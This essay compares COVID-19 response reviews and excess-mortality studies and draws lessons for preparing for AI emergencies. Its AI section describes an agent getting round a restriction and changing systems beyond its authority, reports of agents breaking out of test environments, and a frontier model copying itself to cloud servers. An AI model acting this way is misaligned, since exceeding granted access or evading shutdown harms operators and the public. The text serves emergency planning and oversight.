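# Lessons from COVID-19 response reviews for governing AI emergencies

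## Pandemic reviews and AI emergencies: the background

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease that spread from the Chinese city of Wuhan to almost every country in 2020. Governments faced the virus within a few months of one another but handled it very differently, and their countries' death rates also varied widely. Parliaments, commissions and researchers have been trying to work out why ever since. Many of their findings appear in response reviews, which are official or independent examinations of how a government handled an emergency. Some came out before the emergency ended.

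Governments are now preparing for emergencies that artificial intelligence might cause. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament in October, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said the country must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) act beyond their instructions. Narayan promised a specialist capability for responding to the major ones. Planners have little experience with AI emergencies, so some turn to other fields. Isaak Mengesha, then at the University of Amsterdam, argues that safety policies for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) concentrate on prevention and neglect what institutions should do once prevention fails. Mengesha looks for models in nuclear safety, critical infrastructure and pandemic preparedness.

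The pandemic is an obvious source of lessons for AI emergencies because officials had to make very large decisions before they understood the threat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in AI policy as the "evidence dilemma". Early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The two questions are therefore which institutional features helped governments decide well while they knew little about the virus, and whether the same features would help with AI.

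### The pandemic in outline

On 31 December 2019 the China office of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, found a notice about "viral pneumonia" on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO's timeline (WHO 2020) shows how unevenly the facts arrived. By 9 January Chinese authorities had identified a new coronavirus, and two days later WHO had its genetic sequence. Thailand reported the first case outside China on 13 January. The next day WHO told journalists that limited spread between people was "certainly possible", but also tweeted that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of it. By 21 January WHO's regional office thought it very clear that people were infecting one another.

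WHO's strongest formal alarm at the time was a declaration of a "public health emergency of international concern". A committee of 15 independent experts met on 22 and 23 January to advise on whether to declare one, and split evenly. Several members thought they had too little information for a yes-or-no decision with no intermediate level of warning. The committee met again on 30 January and advised declaring an emergency, which WHO's Director-General did that day. At that point there were 98 known cases and no deaths in 18 countries outside China.

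WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, according to *From outbreak to pandemic*, a news summary of the agency's own account. By then the first wave had reached Europe. The British government issued advisory restrictions on 16 March and imposed a mandatory lockdown from 23 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. A second wave followed in the autumn. Britain approved a vaccine and began giving it in December 2020, as the more transmissible Alpha variant was driving cases up again. The Delta variant emerged in March 2021. Omicron, which was milder but spread much faster, arrived the following winter. More than 30,000 people in the UK died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022, even though most of the vaccination campaign was over. WHO ended the international emergency on 5 May 2023, three years and three months after declaring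 it. PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas, reported that deaths and hospital admissions were falling by then and that most people had some immunity.

### Counting the dead

Anyone who wants to know which governments did well needs a measure of harm that works across countries, and official COVID-19 death counts are a poor one. A country that tests few people records few COVID-19 deaths. Researchers therefore prefer excess mortality, which is the number of deaths above what earlier years would lead one to expect, whatever cause the death certificates give:

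excess deaths = deaths from all causes − expected deaths

WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths worldwide from 2020 to 2023, while countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths. The worst year was 2021, when deaths exceeded the expected level by 10.4 million, or 17.9%. These figures imply about 58.1 million expected deaths and 68.5 million total deaths that year.

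WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) lists several reasons for the gap between those last two numbers. Some people died of COVID-19 without being tested. Others died of something else because hospitals were full or because they stayed away. Lockdowns narrowed the gap by preventing some deaths from road accidents and seasonal flu, and a few countries had fewer deaths than expected, so their excess was negative. The measure therefore includes the effects of both the virus and the response. This is mostly an advantage for judging governments, but the number alone cannot separate the two.

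The weak point of excess mortality is the expected number of deaths, which nobody can observe. If the 2021 baseline were set 1% higher, at 58.7 million, the same 68.5 million deaths would give an excess of 9.8 million, about 6% less. The effect is much bigger for a country that came through the pandemic well. If 100,000 deaths were expected and 101,000 occurred, a 1% higher baseline would eliminate the excess. Many countries also lack timely death records, so WHO extrapolates from places with good data, which may differ from them in age, health care and other ways. Small differences in rank are therefore often not meaningful, though a large gap between two countries with reliable death registers is.

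### Eliminating, suppressing or mitigating a disease

Countries also differed in their goals. Trauer, Marais and colleagues (2021) distinguish three options by how one would know that each had succeeded, in a letter to the *Medical Journal of Australia* titled *Time for a clear national COVID‐19 strategy*.

- **Elimination** aims at no local cases at all, apart from infected travellers in quarantine.
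- **Suppression** accepts a little local spread and keeps it from growing. Its test is an effective reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect) of no more than one.
- **Mitigation** lets more people catch the disease, and succeeds if hospitals can still cope.

Elimination and suppression are easy to confuse when case numbers are low. Trauer and colleagues point out that a reproduction number of one is compatible with five, ten or fifty new cases a day, so a country pursuing suppression can hold steady at very different levels of infection. Under suppression, the virus is always present and restrictions have to continue, whereas a country that has eliminated it can return to near-normal life but needs very strict border controls and sudden local restrictions whenever a case gets through.

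The strategies also differ in when governments impose their strictest measures. Baker, Wilson and Blakely (2020), in *Elimination could be the optimal response strategy for covid-19*, explain that a government pursuing mitigation usually tightens restrictions as the epidemic grows and saves the most disruptive ones, such as closing schools, for the peak. A government pursuing elimination escalates quickly to break the chains of infection. *New Zealand's COVID-19 elimination strategy* describes how the country committed to elimination on 23 March 2020 and went into national lockdown three days later. Most of Europe and North America pursued suppression, in some cases after starting with mitigation.

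Sorting countries into these categories takes some judgment. Australia had the same goal as New Zealand but generally called its policy "aggressive suppression", and Sweden seems to have changed course partway. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that no international definition of elimination existed, and suggest one that would include a set period without new community cases, such as 28 days, and enough testing to make the absence of cases credible. Two of the three also helped design New Zealand's strategy, a possible source of bias when they compare its results with those of other countries.

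### AI incidents, AI emergencies and loss of control

An AI incident is any event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly does, or acts outside its authorised limits. This definition is somewhat wider than that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "incident" for events that lead to actual harm to health, infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment, and classifies near misses as "hazards". For emergency planning, near misses should also count as incidents, largely because they give useful warning. The Future Society (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI governance, likewise wants institutions to investigate incidents and learn from them before they cascade into society-wide crises.

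An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system or its users cause or threaten severe harm faster than ordinary regulation can respond. Most AI incidents do not meet this definition.

In the first scenario, attackers use an AI model to find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, then exploit them in many places on the same night. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in real cyber operations.

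In the second, a model helps someone with little training make a biological weapon. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give a novice meaningful help. Those results fall well short of showing that a novice would succeed, but a government might have to act on evidence that is not much stronger.

In the third scenario, a company gives an agent access to its computer systems for an ordinary task, and the agent gets round a restriction and begins changing systems it has no authority to touch. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that agents have recently broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagine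 a more serious case, in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They use it to ask a government who would notice if this happened today, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal power it would need to have the machines shut down.

Their pilot study suggests that existing institutions would cope better with biological and cyber emergencies than with loss of control. Governments could respond to the first two partly with systems they already have, but those systems would mostly not help with loss of control. This result is tentative because the team assessed only 13 of the 65 government capabilities on its list, and each assessment is based on at most two ratings.

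Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. The agent in the third scenario causes an incident as soon as it exceeds its authority. Loss of control begins if the company tries to stop the agent and fails.

Other definitions are much narrower. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition from the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers only systems that are outside anyone's control and where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared many published definitions, found no consensus, and instead proposed three degrees of loss of control, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" is harmful but fairly easy to contain,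 "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as harmful as possible, with human extinction as the example.

Stix and colleagues worry that a vague term will lead people to raise false alarms over minor events, and a wide definition does carry that risk. But the narrow definition seems worse for planning, because an event meets it only once recovery has become extremely expensive or impossible, and an emergency team needs to be called well before then. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study for the British government, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response.

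### Who knows what is happening, and who can stop it

A few companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. CNAS (2025), a Washington national security think tank, describes the US government as "playing catch-up" with a handful of firms that have the technical expertise. Detection depends on the same firms. Somani and colleagues note that it relies on the tests developers run before releasing a model and on their monitoring afterwards, with limited checking by outsiders. The developer is also usually the first party able to withdraw a model or cut an agent's access.

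Cloud and data-centre operators can intervene more crudely, by switching off the machines on which a model runs. Crisis arrangements do not always include these operators. The Strategist, a policy site, points out that the Australian law under which the government works with owners of critical infrastructure does not treat frontier AI computing as a distinct source of risk.

Evaluation agencies are public bodies that test AI models and advise government on their capabilities and risks. They exist largely so that ministers do not have to rely entirely on what the companies tell them. Britain's AI Security Institute, launched in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan. This expertise does not give the institute legal authority, however. According to a January 2026 House of Lords Library briefing, the government intended to put the institute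 on a statutory footing but had yet to publish a bill. In November the Commons committee still listed statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop among the gaps in British law.

Ministries and security agencies hold any legal powers that exist, and usually share them. Four bodies, including the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, jointly issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). China gives its regulators power over developers earlier. As *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) explains, providers of generative models that could sway or mobilise the public must register them and pass a security assessment before release.

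### The stages of a response

Gruetzemacher takes the standard sequence for handling cybersecurity incidents from the US standards agency NIST: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. This sequence suits an organisation dealing with its own computers. A government in an emergency depends on people and machines it does not own, so it also has to compel and persuade, which brings the total to seven stages.

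| Stage | In the pandemic | In an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Write pandemic plans, rehearse them, settle who leads | Decide which ministry takes charge if a company cannot stop its agent |
| Detect | Test patients, watch for unusual clusters of illness | Monitor models in use, report incidents |
| Assess | Work out how the virus spreads and how deadly it is | Examine the model and what it can do |
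| Act | Close borders, trace contacts, advise people to keep apart | Delay a release, withdraw a model, isolate servers |
| Compel | Order lockdowns and quarantine | Order a developer or data centre to shut a system down |
| Persuade | Explain the rules and the reasons for them | Warn the public, get firms to disconnect or repair their systems |
| Review | Adjust and lift restrictions, hold inquiries | Decide when a model may return, publish what went wrong |

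In practice the stages overlap, and governments repeat them. Review in particular has to start early. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that when the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland entered the first lockdown, none of them had a strategy for when or how to leave it.

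## What the reviews of national COVID-19 responses concluded

Response reviews are the natural place to start looking for what helped some governments decide well, because reviewers could often question ministers and read internal papers, which most researchers cannot do. Nearly all the reviewers thought their governments had prepared badly, and several thought they should have acted earlier. They disagreed about mandatory lockdowns, school closures and vaccine mandates. They were much more successful at establishing what a government did than at showing what would have worked better.

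The main reviews had very different sponsors.

| Country | Who commissioned it | Who carried it out | Published | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Prime minister | Statutory inquiry under a retired judge | In stages from 2024 | Ill prepared; "too little, too late" |
| Sweden | Government | Expert commission | Final report 2022 | Voluntary approach right, early measures too few and too late |
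| New Zealand, first phase | Labour government | Royal commission under an epidemiologist | 2024 | Elimination worked; vaccine mandates had lasting costs |
| New Zealand, second phase | National-led coalition | Royal commission under a barrister | 2026 | Did well overall, but adapted too slowly to new variants |
| Australia | Prime minister | Panel of three without royal commission powers | 2024 | Fared well despite lacking plans |
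| Norway | Government | Expert commission | 2021 and 2022 | Handled it well despite poor preparation |
| Denmark | Parliament | Independent experts | 2021 | Quick decisions, with power concentrated around the prime minister |
| Netherlands | Government | Independent safety board | 2022 and 2023 | Poorly prepared; overlooked nursing homes at first |
| Singapore | Government | The government itself | 2023 | Handled it well, with some admitted mistakes |
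| US | No public body | Private group of 34 experts | 2023 | Strong science, weak public institutions |
| US | House of Representatives | Subcommittee with a Republican majority | 2024 | Lockdowns and long school closures did more harm than good |

### Four large inquiries

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry is the biggest of these reviews. Its chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, can compel people to give evidence. Its public hearings ran from June 2023 to March 2026, according to the government's page for the inquiry's *Vaccines and therapeutics (Module 4) Report*. In her first report, published in July 2024, Hallett concluded that the UK was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, let alone the COVID-19 pandemic.

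Her second report, in November 2025, covered political decisions in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast from January 2020 to May 2022. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), 166 people testified in person, including former prime ministers and first ministers. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett summed up the response of all four governments as "too little, too late". She accepted that ministers often had no good option and at first knew little about the virus, but she called February 2020 a lost month because the warning signs from China were already there. She was harsher about the autumn, calling it "inexcusable" that the governments repeated many of their mistakes when scientists had long predicted a second wave and data and testing had improved.

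The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published five more reports in 2026. In March it concluded that healthcare "came close to collapse", according to its *We coped, but only just* (2026). In April it praised the vaccine rollout as a "success story", according to Newswav's *Covid-19 inquiry latest*. The inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* lists a July report on the procurement of protective equipment, ventilators and oxygen. Marsden's *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* (2026) highlights the October report's findings that social care was an "afterthought" at the start and that the health secretary's claim of a "protective ring" around care homes was unfounded. November's report covered testing and contact tracing. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* reported that Britain had a reliable test in January 2020 but too little coordinated laboratory capacity, so widespread community testing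 stopped by March.

Some people who wanted a thorough inquiry are unhappy with the Covid Inquiry. According to McNicholls Vale (2026) in *Covid group receive “most disappointing report to date”*, the leaders of a Welsh Covid group had expected the November report to examine at least three critical failures in Wales. Paton (2026) complains in *The Covid Inquiry has a care home blindspot* that the reports offer glimpses of what went wrong without reaching the heart of it.

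Sweden's government appointed its COVID-19 commission early in the pandemic, in summer 2020. In its final report, the commission (2022) concluded that the country had come through relatively well. Sweden's excess mortality for 2020 and 2021 was among the lowest in Europe, although at times in spring 2020 its death rate was among the highest. The commissioners thought it "fundamentally correct" to rely mainly on advice that people follow voluntarily, but that the government should have done more in February and March 2020. They had fewer complaints about economic policy, where ministers put speed before precision and used only half of the more than 300 billion kronor they had set aside for special measures in 2020.

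New Zealand had one royal commission in two phases. The Labour government set it up in December 2022 under the epidemiologist Tony Blakely. The New Zealand Government's *Royal Commission of Inquiry (COVID-19 Lessons) Order 2022* (2022) told the commissioners to avoid "a legalistic and adversarial approach" and to draw lessons from February 2020 to October 2022. It barred them from examining vaccine efficacy, among other things. Their 713-page report came out in November 2024 and made 39 recommendations. RNZ's *Government releases first Royal Commission Covid-19 report* (2024) reports that they drew on evidence from 1,600 people and nearly 400 meetings.

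By then a coalition led by the National Party had replaced Labour and ordered a second phase to examine the use of vaccines, lockdowns and testing between February 2021 and October 2022. The barrister Grant Illingworth, who had sat on the first phase, chaired it alongside two new commissioners. This time the commissioners held public hearings and received more than 31,000 submissions. In *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), the NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned concluded that the country "did well" and that most decisions were considered and appropriate. It mainly criticised the government for not adapting early enough to later variants. It also found that ministers sometimes acted without enough data or without thinking through all the effects.

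Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an inquiry by an independent three-person panel in September 2023. The panel heard from the former prime minister, state premiers and senior officials, received 2,201 submissions and held 27 roundtables. It concluded in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary* (2024) that Australia fared well compared with countries that suffered heavier losses, even though it had "no playbook" for steps such as closing the border. The panel credited early and decisive leadership and the public's willingness to cooperate. It was more critical of the slow purchase and distribution of vaccines in 2021, which led to extra lockdowns with an estimated direct cost of 31 billion Australian dollars.

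### Smaller reviews and the American accounts

Norway's commissioners also judged the response good overall, but found that the government had not prepared for a pandemic even though it knew one was likely. Denmark's parliament asked independent experts to review only the spring of 2020. The Dutch Safety Board, a permanent body that also investigates accidents, published three reports and especially criticized the authorities for overlooking nursing homes for so long.

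Singapore's government reviewed its own response in a March 2023 white paper. It judged that it had done well overall, but admitted that it had underestimated outbreaks in the dormitories where many migrant workers live and had adjusted its rules so finely that people found them hard to follow. Because the government was assessing itself, its conclusions deserve some suspicion, though its admissions of error are more credible than its praise.

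The United States never created a national commission. The Covid Crisis Group, a panel of 34 experts led by the historian Philip Zelikow, had begun preparing for one, and when none came it published a book, *Lessons from the Covid War*, in 2023. The group argued that the country had excellent science but public institutions that could not turn it into practical action. The House subcommittee, which could subpoena witnesses, gave a different account in December 2024. Its Republican majority concluded that governments had overreached with lockdowns, mask mandates and long school closures, and that the virus most likely came from a laboratory in Wuhan. The majority also praised the programme that sped up vaccine development. The Democratic members issued a separate report. No American account therefore has the cross-party standing that a jointly appointed commission might have had.

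Germany and Ireland started their reviews late. The German parliament set up a commission of members and outside experts in 2025, with a deadline in mid-2027. Ireland chose an evaluation panel that cannot compel anyone to give evidence.

### The OECD's comparison of early evaluations

The OECD made a much broader, though early, comparison. It asked its member governments for evaluations of their own responses, and by May 2021 it had over 256 contributions from 31 countries. *First lessons from government evaluations of COVID‑19 responses* includes only documents that were available to read, concerned the pandemic and were evaluations. It excludes compliance audits and monitoring reports, for instance, because these do not explain what worked and why. OECD staff coded recurring themes in the remaining 67 evaluations, which came from 18 countries, and wrote up 14 "key insights".

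Many governments concluded that they had prepared too little, that their economic support was fast and very large, and that their communication with the public was not always timely or consistent. They had been warned about pandemics, which featured prominently in national risk assessments before 2020.

The gaps in the sample are at least as informative. Of the 67 evaluations, 62 covered response and recovery measures but only 28 covered preparedness. Only 11 assessed whether critical sectors had been ready, and the sector they examined was health. Economic support was covered in 45, mostly to assess whether it was adequate and ran smoothly, without measuring its impact. Evaluators had largely neglected proportionality, meaning whether a measure's benefits justified its costs. Lockdowns and other restrictions were covered in 27, but the OECD still thought the effectiveness of these restrictions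 needed more study. A government facing an AI emergency would want evidence on these points because it would depend on power companies and data centres and might have to shut down services that many people use.

The OECD calls its conclusions preliminary. They also warrant caution because governments chose what to evaluate and what to send to the OECD during the first fifteen months of the pandemic. The sample may therefore reflect which questions officials found convenient as much as which ones mattered.

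### Where the reviewers agree

The most common finding is that countries were poorly prepared. The Swedish commissioners said their country lacked supplies and its decision-makers were not mentally ready. New Zealand's pandemic planning was specific to influenza. Australia had no plan for enforced quarantine. Reviewers in several countries also criticised unclear leadership, the way governments obtained expert advice, and confusing messages to the public. Hallett and the Swedish commissioners concluded that their governments should have acted earlier in 2020, while the Australian panel partly credited early action for Australia's results.

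Most of the reviews found that the harm fell very unevenly. In Sweden the virus spread to many care homes, some older people did not receive hospital treatment that could have helped them, and many died alone. The British and Dutch reviews reported similar findings about care homes. The Swedish commission added that official advice suited a well-educated middle class. People can work from home if they have enough space and a job they can do on a computer, but not if they drive a bus or share a small flat with their parents.

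Governments also imposed restrictions without examining the side effects closely enough. Hallett found this in all four parts of the UK. New Zealand's second-phase commissioners were less critical, and thought ministers knew the main effects of lockdowns but needed better data. The first recommendation in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary Report* is that Australian decision-makers fully account for wider health, economic and social impacts.

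The reviews agree less about spending than they did in 2021. The Swedish commissioners approved of fast and generous support in their final report. Four years later, New Zealand's commissioners were more concerned about the cost. According to Newstalk ZB's *Covid-19 inquiry*, they found that the country had ended up "in a weaker position to weather the next economic shock" and saw a pressing need to reduce public debt. Reviewers seem likely to focus more on debt, and less on the businesses saved, when they write after a crisis rather than during it, but the two countries also spent differently, so comparing them is not a clean test of this.

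Agreement between reviewers is somewhat weaker evidence than the number of reports suggests, because the reviewers read one another's work. New Zealand's order required the first-phase commissioners to use earlier reviews from home and abroad, and the British inquiry later took New Zealand's second report as evidence, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report by NZ Royal Commission titled Whitiki Aotearoa* (2026) records. This matters little for facts that each team checked in its own country's files, such as whether a quarantine plan existed. It matters more for judgements about what would have helped, because reviewers can repeat these from earlier reports without anyone having tested them.

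### Lockdowns, schools and vaccine mandates

The British and Swedish reviews appear to have reached opposite verdicts on mandatory lockdowns. Hallett rejects the criticism that the four British governments were wrong to order one in March 2020. They had clear advice that uncontrolled growth in infections would cost an unacceptable number of lives, and she thinks they had no choice by then. The Swedish commissioners were not convinced that long or repeated mandatory lockdowns are a necessary response to a serious new epidemic. They pointed out that many countries with such lockdowns fared considerably worse than Sweden. They also thought that only a very extreme threat could justify so great a loss of freedom, and doubted that people would keep accepting it.

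Both Hallett and the Swedish commissioners wanted firm measures at the start, partly to buy time. Hallett does not advocate lockdowns, and thinks Britain might conceivably have avoided one if it had introduced its milder restrictions before 16 March. The Swedish commissioners thought Sweden should have temporarily closed shopping centres, restaurants, hairdressers and other indoor venues in the middle of March, and banned entry to the country for a while. Hallett and the commissioners differ over what a government should do once it has missed the chance to act early.

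Neither case is conclusive on that question. Hallett relies heavily on the forecasts ministers had at the time, which are a fair basis for judging ministers but do not show how the epidemic would have gone without a legal order. The Swedish comparison between countries is also weak, because governments with severe outbreaks are more likely to impose lockdowns. The commissioners wrote that the effect of lockdowns was "highly uncertain", at least on the knowledge available in early 2022.

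Sweden kept preschools and schools for younger children open and moved older pupils and university students to distance learning. The commissioners thought this was the right balance. In Britain, Hallett criticised governments for not properly examining what closing schools would do to children's education and health. She did not conclude that schools should have stayed open throughout, and she blamed the closures of January 2021 on the failure to act sooner against the Alpha variant. The OECD found that the early evaluations mentioned the effects of closures on learning only in passing, so they are not much use here.

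Vaccine mandates, which made vaccination a condition of certain jobs or activities, divided opinion in New Zealand. The first-phase commissioners thought the mandates had "substantial, long-lasting impacts", according to NZ Herald's *Royal Commission of Inquiry into Covid-19 has released its first phase report*. They linked the mandates to lower uptake of other vaccines and to the protesters' occupation of Parliament's grounds, which they considered the country's most significant civil unrest for some time. The second-phase commissioners wanted to keep vaccination requirements available for another pandemic but use them "with great care". They found that the government introduced some requirements too slowly, kept some too long and took some too far, according to passages of their report extracted in *Covid-19 Inquiry* by Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues. The Ministry of Health (2026) noted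 that expert advice on mandates for 12-to-17-year-olds reached ministers late or in unclear form.

In Britain, according to Newswav, Hallett's inquiry concluded that compulsory vaccination for care workers was a "political" decision not led by clinical advice. That finding does not show whether the policy saved lives. In their first report, the New Zealand commissioners could not determine whether mandates saved lives either, because their terms of reference excluded vaccine efficacy. Without knowing how many infections and deaths a mandate prevented, they could not judge whether it was worth the social harm.

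### How far to trust a response review

Reviewers know how events turned out, which can bias their judgment of earlier decisions. New Zealand's second-phase commissioners raise this problem in their foreword, writing that what looks obvious now "was often far from clear at the time". Hallett says she judged decisions in their context. Readers can check this by asking whether each of her criticisms rests on something ministers knew at the time.

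Many of the Swedish criticisms are fair given what officials knew at the time. The commissioners note that by early March 2020, officials knew that northern Italy was badly affected, that many Swedes took winter holidays there, and that older people were at particularly high risk. The commissioners' view that returning travellers should have stayed at home for a week therefore relies little on hindsight. By contrast, New Zealand's commissioners introduce their finding that some vaccination requirements lasted too long with the words "in hindsight", and it is better read as advice for next time than as criticism of ministers.

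Hindsight can also protect a government that took a bad gamble and got lucky, because it will probably face few questions about it. Hallett did examine one such case. Officials had repeatedly named a variant that could escape the vaccines as the biggest strategic risk, but the governments had no detailed plan for it, and then Omicron turned out to be milder. She concluded that the consequences would have been disastrous if the variant had been as severe as earlier ones or the vaccines had been less effective.

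A harder problem is that politicians choose their own reviewers and decide what they may examine. Brooke van Velden, the minister in charge of New Zealand's second phase, argued in Scoop's *Government Receives Final COVID Inquiry Report* that the first phase had narrow terms "set by the same Government that made the decisions". One critic told 1News (2024) that Blakely's part in planning the response had compromised the first phase. The criticism has some merit, because Blakely also co-wrote the 2020 article arguing that elimination could be the best strategy, with Michael Baker and Nick Wilson, and then chaired the official review of that strategy.

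But the second phase was not free of politics. The Spinoff's *A Covid inquiry ends and another begins* reports that two of the coalition parties, ACT and New Zealand First, had made a broader inquiry a condition of joining the government. The period it covered excluded 2020, when elimination was most successful, and included the long Auckland lockdown and the mandates. The former deputy prime minister, Grant Robertson, refused to appear at the public hearings and called them a "show trial", according to 1News' *Final Covid verdict* (2026). The commissioners' overall verdict was still favourable, and it is more persuasive than the same words from the first phase because they were appointed by a government that had campaigned against its predecessor's record.

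The political argument continued on the day the report was published. The health minister, Simeon Brown, told reporters that the report showed the previous government had ignored evidence and warnings (RNZ, 2026). Robertson and the former prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, answered that they "got a lot right. More than most" (RNZ, 2026).

The terms of Australia's inquiry excluded decisions that state and territory governments had made on their own. The Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, objected to this and to the panel's lack of royal commission powers, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *COVID-19 inquiry*. It also complained that two of the panel's three members had supported the state of Victoria's strict lockdowns. In October 2023, a month after Albanese announced the panel, the Senate asked its Legal and Constitutional Affairs References Committee to consider what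 a royal commission should cover. Only three of 559 submissions opposed having one, according to the committee's *Introduction and context* (2024), although people who write to such a committee are not a cross-section of the public. Parliament of Australia's *Terms of reference and recommendations* records that the Australian Human Rights Commission wanted a royal commission to examine whether the restrictions had been disproportionate. A reviewer in Pearls and Irritations' *COVID 19 Response Inquiry Report* nevertheless thought the panel's work was impressive and comprehensive within its limits.

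The exclusion limited learning as well as accountability. From the middle of 2020, some Australian states returned to something like normal life while others had long lockdowns, even though they shared a national government and had much the same health system. Comparing them might have taught more than another account of what the national government did.

Most reviewers look closely at only one country, so they have nothing to compare it with. New Zealand's first-phase commissioners had to consider foreign reviews without travelling abroad or inviting visitors. Hallett could compare four governments. She contrasts Scotland with Wales. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures in autumn 2020 and saw cases grow more gradually, while Wales had the highest age-standardised death rate of the four from August to December. In Northern Ireland, a one-week gap in restrictions coincided with a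 25% rise in cases. These comparisons are suggestive, but they cover only four nations, which differed in more than their rules.

The biggest weakness of reviews as evidence is that reviewers tend to identify what was missing and recommend it without showing that it would have changed the result. Hallett did try to show this for timing, citing modelling which estimated that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. That figure depends on the model and only covers the period up to 1 July 2020, so it doesn't show how many of those people would have died in a later wave. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry notes that the head of Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to it in February 2026 about how it had presented the modelling. Still, most recommendations lack even an estimate that others can challenge.

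Hallett found Britain ill prepared, and the Australian panel found almost the same lack of planning in Australia, yet Britain did badly and Australia did well. If nearly all governments lacked adequate plans, that lack cannot by itself explain why some countries lost many more people than others. Better plans might have helped all of them, but the reviews do not establish by how much.

*Whītiki Aotearoa*, a report by New Zealand's royal commission, argues in its closing pages that clear thinking about problems, options and evidence is useful in ordinary times too. It adds that governments are more likely to build what they need successfully in a calm period than in a rush. This is a sensible reason to make cheap improvements, but it doesn't help a minister choose among many expensive ones. By the time New Zealand set up the commission, 75 reviews within government had produced 1,639 recommendations.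 The commission's two phases added another 63.

One way to choose is to ask what would probably have happened under a different policy. PHCC, a public health centre at the University of Otago, urged the second-phase commissioners to compare almost two years of elimination with the conventional path that most countries took. Its researchers, some of whom helped design the elimination strategy, think the comparison favours it. But the method needs data from many countries, which a national inquiry is poorly placed to collect.

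## Which features of countries went with fewer deaths

Researchers who compared many countries found that those with less corruption, stronger rule of law and more trust between citizens tended to have fewer deaths. Scores that rated countries' preparedness before the pandemic predicted deaths poorly, so ratings of how ready governments or companies are for an AI emergency may be unreliable too.

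### How the comparisons work

A cross-country study starts with an outcome, such as excess deaths per 100,000 people. The researchers adjust it for things a government cannot change during an emergency, usually including age, income and climate. In effect, they estimate how each country would have fared if it had been average in these respects. They then test whether countries with certain institutional features, such as low corruption, did better after the adjustment.

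Adjusting for age greatly changes how countries compare. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, estimated that by the end of September 2021 the virus had killed 3.4 of every 1,000 people it infected worldwide, compared with 0.5 in Singapore and 16.6 in Portugal. Age alone accounted for 46.7% of the variation between countries. An unadjusted comparison of Portugal with Zambia would mostly reflect Portugal's older population.

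Even after careful adjustment, it is hard to tell which features mattered, because there are only about 200 countries and dozens of possible explanations. These explanations also overlap, since rich countries tend to have older populations, less corruption and more accurate death counts. A pattern across countries also may not hold for individuals. If countries with more trust had fewer infections, trusting people were not necessarily less likely to catch the virus.

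### Preparedness and trust in 177 countries

The best-known preparedness index is the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published in October 2019. Its compilers used public sources to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms and general risk (Goldschmidt, *The Global Health Security Index*, 2022). The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, but Hallett later found Britain ill prepared. WHO runs a separate scheme, the Joint External Evaluation, which countries join voluntarily.

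Bollyky and colleagues tested both schemes and their components against results in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They split deaths into two parts:

deaths per person = infections per person × deaths per infection

A government can reduce infections by stopping the virus from spreading, and deaths per infection by treating patients well. The team adjusted infections for season, altitude, income, population density and likely earlier exposure to related viruses. They adjusted deaths per infection for age, income, obesity, smoking and several other risks. Then they tested 28 features of countries one at a time. About one test in twenty looks significant by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05, so they divided that threshold by 28 and required a p-value below 0.0018.

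None of the 12 preparedness measures had a meaningful association with infections or with deaths per infection, and neither did hospital beds or health spending. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low preparedness scores but also low adjusted infection and fatality rates, although nobody counted all infections and the estimates for a country like Burundi depend heavily on modelling. Bollyky and colleagues point out that the measures' designers meant them to help governments find gaps, not to predict results. This is a fair defence of the measures, but it doesn't justify using the rankings to judge which countries were safe.

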